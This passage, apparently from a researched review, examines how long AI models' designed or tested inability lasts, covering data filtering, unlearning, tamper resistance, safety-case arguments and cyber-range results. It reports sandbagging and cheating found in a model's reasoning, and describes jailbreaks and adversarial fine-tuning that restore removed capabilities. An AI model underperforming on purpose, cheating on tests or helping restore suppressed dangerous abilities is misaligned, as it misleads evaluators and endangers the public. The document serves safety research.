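# How long designed inability lasts: data filtering and capability removal under model scale, fine-tuning and new model generations

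## What does it mean to build a model that cannot do something?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, get most of their abilities from their training text. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or adapt it to a particular job.

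Pretraining doesn't separate useful knowledge from harmful knowledge, so a model that learns from the public literature on viruses also learns the parts that would help someone make a virus more dangerous. In data filtering, the developer removes selected documents or tokens from the training data before the model learns from them. Where this works, the model has a designed inability, meaning it lacks a capability because the developer deliberately chose the training data or training method to bring about that lack.

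A model's inability to do something matters more when its weights are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can screen requests and answers and can withdraw the model. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A download does not include the developer's screening software, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on weapons-related biology. They call users' freedom to modify the weights the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

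In a harmless example of capability removal, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that were meant to be good at biology but not medicine. Medicine was the forget domain, which is the subject the developer wants the model to lack. Biology was part of the retain domain, which covers everything the model should still be good at. Symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology counted as medicine, while public health, psychiatry and non-medical genetics did not. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, and one of the filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

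### Refusing, suppressing and never having learned

A model that gives no useful answer about botulism may still contain the information but be trained to refuse. Developers produce this behaviour with refusal training, which is fine-tuning on examples where the right response to a certain kind of request is a polite refusal. This leaves the medical knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around the refusal) or a little more fine-tuning makes it accessible again.

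The developer may instead have suppressed the knowledge by unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a capability it has learned. An unlearned model may answer badly rather than refuse. Much of what it knew can still survive in the weights. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as typically putting a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

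A model whose developer filtered the medical texts out of its training data has no hidden medical knowledge to recover, so somebody has to supply it from outside. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the O'Brien experiments, argues that filtering is attractive because a model that does not know how to make a bomb is little help with bombs even if it never refuses.

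In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish suppression from removal and classify refusal training as suppression. They add that unlearning methods presented as removal have often left traces that re-emerge. Refusal is worth treating separately when asking how long an inability lasts, because testers can usually spot a refusal and work around it, whereas an unlearned model can score exactly the same as one that never learned the material.

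Scores alone are therefore not enough to identify the kind of failure. When Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with an unlearned one, the unlearned model began with the worst predictions on medical text but needed the least training to catch up. A better measure is the recovery cost, which is the steps (single updates of the weights), tokens, computation or money needed to bring a model up to a stated level on the forget domain. That level is usually the performance of an unfiltered twin, a model with the same design and training budget but unfiltered data. Another measure, the effective compute slowdown, requires no attack. It is the filtered model's training computation divided by the amount an unfiltered model would need to do as well on the forget domain.

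Filtered models still answer questions about the removed subject, but with fluent nonsense, as the botulism answer shows, so a developer may well want to add refusal training. The two methods combine better than one might expect. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions at about twice the rate of an otherwise identical unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

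"Never learned" also probably does not make sense for every kind of bad behaviour. Filtering out toxic text does not reliably yield a model that resists producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, and fails on propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning drug doses but probably not from learning to be rude. Their hypothesis is plausible but speculative, and was proposed to reconcile conflicting experiments.

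### Tested inability and the safety case

Several British industries require or use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how this could work for advanced AI. Such a case can include an inability argument, which holds that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. The paper sets a demanding standard for this argument: the system must be incapable in any realistic setting, even with its weights public and every restriction removed. It compares such a system to a would-be diamond thief who is an infant and cannot yet walk. A thief in jail may also fail to steal the diamond, but that argument depends on the jail, so the paper classes it as a control argument. An argument that relies on the screening software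 around a closed model is also a control argument.

The proposed evidence of inability comes mainly from testing. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways the system could cause the harm, then designs safe proxy tasks that any system capable of the harm should be able to do. If the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning meant to help it succeed, that counts as evidence of inability. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and if it is done poorly, the failures are weak evidence.

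A tested inability is one established by testing, with nothing done to cause it. Clymer and colleagues think it can support a strong argument that weak systems are safe, but they expect that argument to stop working as systems improve. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

A model can fail a test for many reasons, including clumsy prompting and deliberate underperformance. Designed inability adds evidence about the cause: if the developer can show that the medical texts never entered the training data, there is some reason to expect the model to fail even on prompts that nobody has tried. O'Brien and colleagues connect filtering to safety cases. They cite earlier arguments that a model which withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour, and conclude that filtering may also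 be useful for closed models.

A filtered model still needs testing, because every filter misses something and a record of what a developer removed is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. Testers can also compare the filtered model with its twin trained on unfiltered data, a comparison that an ordinary evaluation lacks. Since the two models differ only in their training data, a gap between their abilities can be attributed to the filter.

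### Four ways an inability can end

One premise that Clymer and colleagues list is that the systems must stay incapable of the proxy tasks even as they learn or people modify them during the deployment window, the period the safety case covers. A designed inability can fail to meet this premise, or last but stop being useful, in four ways.

Some medical text always slips through a filter. If a developer applies the same filter to the data for a larger, more capable model, that model may learn more from a few stray paragraphs on antibiotics. Rathi and Radford found the opposite at the sizes they trained, where filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse.

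**A model can infer the missing knowledge, or someone can supply it.** Out-of-context reasoning means inferring something from facts that are spread across the training data but absent from the prompt. A model trained on enough chemistry and cell biology might work out what a drug does even if its training data never mentions the drug. Siddiqui and colleagues list this kind of re-derivation from harmless data as one of the things that complicate filtering.

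A simpler way to restore a missing ability is to put the relevant information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models scored near chance when given only the questions, but not far below the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract, with no change to their weights. They also point out that this is less of a worry because a person who can look up the right passage for the model could have read it without the model. That is less reassuring when the hard part is understanding the passage.

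**Adversarial fine-tuning** is further training of a released model by someone who wants to restore a removed capability. For the example model, this would mean training it on medical papers. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to restore the capability through such training or any other change to the weights.

**A successor replaces the model.** The next release has its own training data and its own filter, or no filter. The old model still lacks medical knowledge, but people now use one that has it. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators reassess a system before extending its deployment window, and a new model would need at least as thorough an assessment.

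The developer controls only some of the ways the inability can end. It decides whether to scale up and what goes into its next model, and it can test the larger or newer model before release. Users control the prompts. If the model is open-weight, they can also train it further, and the developer cannot take that ability back. A competitor's unfiltered model can also make the inability irrelevant without anyone changing the filtered one.

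### Durable against whom, at what cost, for how long

Calling a model's inability durable means little without specifying the attacker it must withstand. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and a limited budget, for instance 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, since they could train an unprotected model of their own. The exclusion is reasonable, because no safeguard in a model's weights can prevent someone from training another model.

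The effort required to restore a removed capability also needs a unit, because the same attack can seem large in training steps and small in dollars. O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of the same attack at about $50 of computing time per run, if the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

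O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more. Their hopes therefore rest mainly on good training data being hard to collect. EleutherAI claims that filtering makes a model resistant to fine-tuning, but not robust to it. It does not expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it is enough against people who have little of it.

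Attackers benefit from the passage of time. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defences against malicious fine-tuning, notes that the defence is fixed at release, while the attacker decides afterwards how much to train. It therefore measures harmfulness as the number of updates rises, instead of at a single stopping point. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that if an attacker has an AI assistant good enough to do the engineering, the main obstacle is cost. A released model cannot be withdrawn, and both computing prices and AI assistants will change while it remains available.

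In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that tests of such defences easily make them look more durable than they are, and they ask researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats. For the model without medicine, a narrow claim that an experiment could refute might be that a person with one rented processor and no collection of medical papers cannot make it as capable in medicine as its unfiltered twin for less than a stated sum at this year's prices.

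### Why researchers use stand-in subjects

Published experiments on filtering seldom test the removal of the dangerous knowledge that motivates them. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself help an attacker. Small research models also have too little dangerous ability for researchers to measure its removal. Rathi and Radford chose medical knowledge because they could not afford models large enough to show a measurable effect on dangerous knowledge.

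The most common proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology is WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: general biology, which a model should keep; expert topics such as advanced virology; and instructions for making weapons. The questions come from the middle level and cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the instructions. Maiwald and colleagues used viral proteins instead, because their models learn from protein sequences rather than prose.

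According to Li and colleagues, a low score on WMDP suggests that the model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Inability arguments rely only on the low score, but that score has to reflect what the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

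Even a clean score measures only recall of facts, while real misuse may also require working with images, tools and long plans. The gap between what is measured and actual misuse is wider for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues write that their "metrics are proxies" and that no benchmark yet relates changes in them to biological risk.

Medicine is an unusual stand-in for weapons knowledge because it is so common. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's data contained no medical tokens. Weapons knowledge is presumably far rarer, and it is unclear which way this difference biases the results. Rare material should be easier to remove without damaging the rest of the model. But if the dangerous content sits in a few hundred documents, a filter that misses a handful of them leaves a good part of it in the data.

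The stand-ins also distort estimates of recovery costs. Medical papers and viral sequences are public, so an experimenter playing the attacker gets the training data almost for free, and Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing it from their estimates. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 developing WMDP, which is only a harmless proxy. An attacker seeking the real material might have to spend more, or might need only a small, low-quality dataset. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect in fine-tuning.

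## How long does a test showing inability stay valid?

A developer that filtered nothing out of its training data can still argue that its model is too weak to cause a given harm if someone has tested the model and seen it fail. Developers largely relied on this argument in 2024, often without stating it explicitly. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set it out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI or the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and was then called the AI Safety Institute.

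### From a feared attack to a test score

The argument starts with the broad claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer divides it into risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the system's help would not make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, a more skilled class of attacker.

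Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but people tend to judge what is easy by human standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with human ones in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that fails at a task people find easy might still manage one they find hard.

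The list of risk models can also be incomplete, because governments keep some attack methods secret and AI may enable attacks unlike any seen before. The template has no test for these new kinds of attack, only monitoring after release.

The developer next chooses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding security flaws and another covers exploiting them. To set the threshold, the testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices score without AI help. Experiments with people are the best way to find out, but volunteers may be less determined than criminals. Goemans and colleagues concede that the shortage of reliable data of this kind makes an inability argument less credible.

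Poorly chosen proxy tasks can undermine the rest of the argument. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to pick tasks that its model does badly, so the template calls for outside review. Scoring skills separately may also understate what a model can do when it combines them.

The same reasoning could apply to biology or any other dangerous subject. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a more general version for a widely deployed system, in which the developer lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system has not crossed them.

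### Drawing out the model's best performance

A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker in the risk model, since an amateur will type a few prompts but a government can assign a team. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, adding tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning the model until further work barely raises the score.

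METR's testing routine usually takes at least one or two weeks. Its staff first use a small set of practice tasks to adjust the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, check whether it had enough tokens to finish, and look for cheating.

Even careful testers can miss something because they cannot reproduce improvements that others keep private. A government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws. Someone may also build a better scaffold after release and get more out of the same weights. Goemans and colleagues mainly address this with a conservative threshold, set low enough that a model below it would still be unable to cause harm after a moderate improvement in real use. The margin is the distance between the model's score and the level needed for harm.

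A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, since a model trained on examples of success should find it hard to keep hiding its ability, but they noted that this can fail if the examples don't suit the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which makes failures look like successes. Part of METR's confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so an outside tester still depends to some extent on what the developer discloses.

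In its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute writes that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because small doubts about the tasks, the threshold or sandbagging then matter more. For a more capable system, the developer would also need to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template does not capture this gradual loss of confidence, since it treats each claim as either true or false. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims.

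### Why a passing result expires

A test showing inability applies only to one version of a model at one level of elicitation. Testing does not prevent the model from showing the capability later, whereas data filtering at least helps cause the inability. If the model or the elicitation changes, the old result is weak evidence of what the model can do.

A new version of the same product can also make a test result out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed an Institute simulation of an attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, or later saved version, completed it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts,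 where every earlier model had failed. A safety case that identified the system only by its product name would not have shown that the model had changed.

Other industries already expect to maintain their safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Goemans and colleagues include in their template a revision protocol for updating the case when circumstances change and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. They doubt a company would readily use the emergency protocol, because withdrawing a product is expensive.

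The developer of an open-weight model cannot use this approach at all. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that an open release may need more foresight. The developer would have to set a margin large enough to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as people use the model, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

### Working out an expiry date

It is easier to estimate how soon a new model will cross a threshold that today's models miss. METR measures progress with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour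 horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. Suppose that some harm requires completing 8-hour tasks, and that the best model tested has a 2-hour horizon. The time left is:

months left = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed for harm ÷ horizon measured)

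The margin is a factor of four, or two doublings, which would take 7.2 months at 3.6 months per doubling. This is an estimate of when a new model will reach the 8-hour level, and so when a developer can no longer assume that its next release will fail as the last one did. The tested model itself will not improve in that time.

The same formula gives the margin a developer needs for a result to stay valid for a chosen period. For one year, the harm would have to require tasks about ten times as long as the model can manage. If the harm requires 8-hour tasks, the tested model's horizon could be no more than about 48 minutes for the result to stay valid for one year, and no more than about 5 minutes for two years.

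These periods used to be longer. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. Two doublings would have taken about 14 months at the historical rate and 9 months at the 2025 rate, so a regulator that chose yearly retests based on the historical trend would now be testing too late.

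### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the measured horizon as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 2-hour model really had a 4.6-hour horizon, the test result would stay valid for only about 3 months; if its horizon were 52 minutes, the result would stay valid for more than 11 months. The error would partly cancel out if it affected the estimate of the 8-hour threshold in the same way, but not if the threshold came from expert opinion about an actual attack.

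Increasing task length by the same factor may also not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't affect the example, because 2 and 8 hours are both above that range, but it does affect the two-year margin, because a model with a 5-minute horizon could reach 30 minutes quickly.

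Capability also rises in jumps, as new models are released. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits forecasts made in January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, whereas steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 8. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement could not have settled whether the model had crossed an 8-hour threshold. Cotra explains that the test had too few very long tasks left to separate the best models. METR later warned that readings above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable, and the November measurements used new, harder tasks.

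A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold for the harm in question. Someone who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may need only a much lower rate. However, METR's data suggest that repetition helps less than one might expect. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would help only with the last group. An attack in which many consecutive steps must all succeed might require a success rate far above 50% on each step.

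The largest assumption is that a model's performance on software tasks indicates whether it could cause the harm. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The 8-hour threshold is invented for the example. A real threshold would be hard to justify for laboratory work in biology, where the obstacle might be a failed cell culture that coding skill cannot fix.

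Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI does in actual work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that projected horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google does. If projections for harmful tasks were also 33 times too long, a test result would stay valid for about five more doublings, or another year and a half. The objection is serious for harms that involve messy projects and physical work. It applies less to hacking, because an intruder usually knows whether an attempt has worked, much as in a benchmark.

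Finally, the doubling time may keep falling if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this was happening at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. An outside body would therefore have to set an expiry date without that evidence. The seven months in the example are a rough figure that supports retesting often but does not guarantee safety for that long.

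### A test that the next models passed

The AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test shows how abruptly a tested inability can disappear from one model to the next. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute then built harder simulations, or cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

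In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
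| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. The Institute tested them without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get them to do. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for an inability argument, which has to hold without them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These two conditions matter more. A real company's staff, for example, might have noticed and stopped the intrusion.

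The Institute tested different models rather than watching one model gain an ability over time, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may still be good evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not show that OpenAI's models in general could not break into well-defended networks, because the next one could. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

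The failed attempts also gave little warning of how close the next model was. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. Although these gaps were modest, results on Zero Energy went from no successes to complete success. This fits Goemans and colleagues' concern about scores for separate skills. A full attack chains many steps together, so a small improvement in each could make a large difference to the whole.

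Irregular found almost no difference in evasion between GPT-6 Astra (52%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (51%). If that score reflects how well the models avoid detection, the lack of defenders on Zero Energy may have mattered a good deal. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model broke into the Institute's hardened network every time it finished a run. The two findings need not conflict, since the targets and conditions differed. But a claim that a model "cannot attack hardened targets" means little without a description of the target and of the effort that went into the test.

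### When developers can no longer rule it out

An inability argument can fail before anyone shows that a model is dangerous, because the developer has to prove inability. Once the margin is gone, the tests may not establish whether the model can cause the harm, and that uncertainty is enough to defeat the argument.

Biology reached this point in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for its earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both decisions reflected the limits of the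 companies' tests as much as the abilities of their models.

OpenAI's assessment of its models' hacking ability changed in a similar way in 2026, but much faster. Its safety framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about three months later, it rated that model Critical, and the AI Security Institute said that its own results supported the rating for both models.

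OpenAI's case for releasing these models now depends on controlling their use. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI describes monitoring the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning. A developer that had published the weights of a comparable model could not have used account limits or monitoring once the inability argument failed.

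## How is a capability kept out during training, and how completely?

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model is to delete the documents about it before training. Those documents are hard to find because a pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and checking them all with a large language model would be very expensive. Developers therefore use cheaper filters, and how much the model still learns about the subject depends largely on the mistakes those filters make.

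### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They began with scientific papers collected for WMDP as examples of knowledge to remove. A language model went through about 15,000 of these papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After pruning, the list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". The first stage is a word search for these terms, which takes almost no compute. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.

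The second stage is a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures and exams, where the same knowledge can appear. Because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, they set the classifier to reject a document once its estimated probability reached about 1%. With a cut-off of 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

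The strong filter deletes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million out of 410 million. The weak filter works the same way for most of pretraining but adds the classifier for annealing, a final phase of training on a smaller amount of better and more specialised text. Adding the classifier reduced the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

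The 6.9-billion-parameter models each trained on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in annealing. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining data to match the unfiltered model's total. Filtering added at most 0.83% to the training computation. Language models used about two thirds of that to produce training examples for the classifier. Since a developer needs to produce those examples only once, the percentage should be smaller for a larger model.

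### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models before anyone tried to restore the missing knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on each version of WMDP-Bio.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without the easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
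| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The removal looks more complete on some tests than on others. On the full set of questions, the unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance, and the strong filter removed 12.9 of those points, a little under half. When the researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, the strong filter reduced the score to chance.

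Some of the remaining multiple-choice score is probably test-taking skill. The strongly filtered model still got 49% on the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. But leaving those questions out barely changes the proportion of points that the filter removes, which is then 8.5 of 18.2. The model may have retained some biology knowledge that helps only when it can compare the options, or the options may contain subtler clues. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

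A filtered model could also score badly because the filter deleted the documents that teach a model how multiple-choice tests work. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed the same, which suggests that the filtered model scored lower because it knew less.

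Filtering did little damage to general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The weakly filtered model had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, mostly because it did 7 points better at predicting the last word of a passage. Deleting virology papers is unlikely to have caused that improvement, so differences of a point or two between these models probably mean little.

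The unfiltered model was weak, which limits how far these results apply. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, while OLMo-2 7B, a public model of similar size, scores 67%. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model.

Filtering also did not clearly beat the alternatives at this stage. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning applied after pretraining, disrupts a model's internal processing of text from the domain it is meant to forget. It gave slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering, but filtering suppressed the knowledge slightly better when the model never saw the answer options together. The main argument for filtering is that the missing knowledge is harder to restore, which these first scores do not measure.

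O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding false information to the annealing data. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with plausible errors in one version and obvious nonsense in another. Neither version was convincingly better than filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at guessing.

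### A filter that removed a third

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered examples. On questions from WMDP, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, which makes sense only after subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

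share removed = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ one third

Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points, so a gap of 2.9 points is unlikely to be chance. They found no significant drop on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the filtered model kept two thirds of its above-chance score. In a safety case, how much knowledge remained in the model is more important than the fact that the developer filtered the data.

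The fraction also depends on the baseline, the score assumed for a model with no relevant knowledge. If such a model could get 28% by spotting patterns in the options, the 2.9-point drop would be about half of the knowledge that the test detected. A small change in the baseline makes a large difference because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. The same calculation gives 46% for the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues on the full WMDP-Bio test, but this does not show which filter was better, because the filters had different targets and the models were trained differently.

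Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They compared six classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

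Claude was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers tried the small model both alone and with Claude as a second check. The small model worked alone, but the combination slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions, even though it included the classifier that had ranked first in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for both the classifier's accuracy and the scores of a model trained on the filtered data.

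Such scores have been hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

### What gets past a filter

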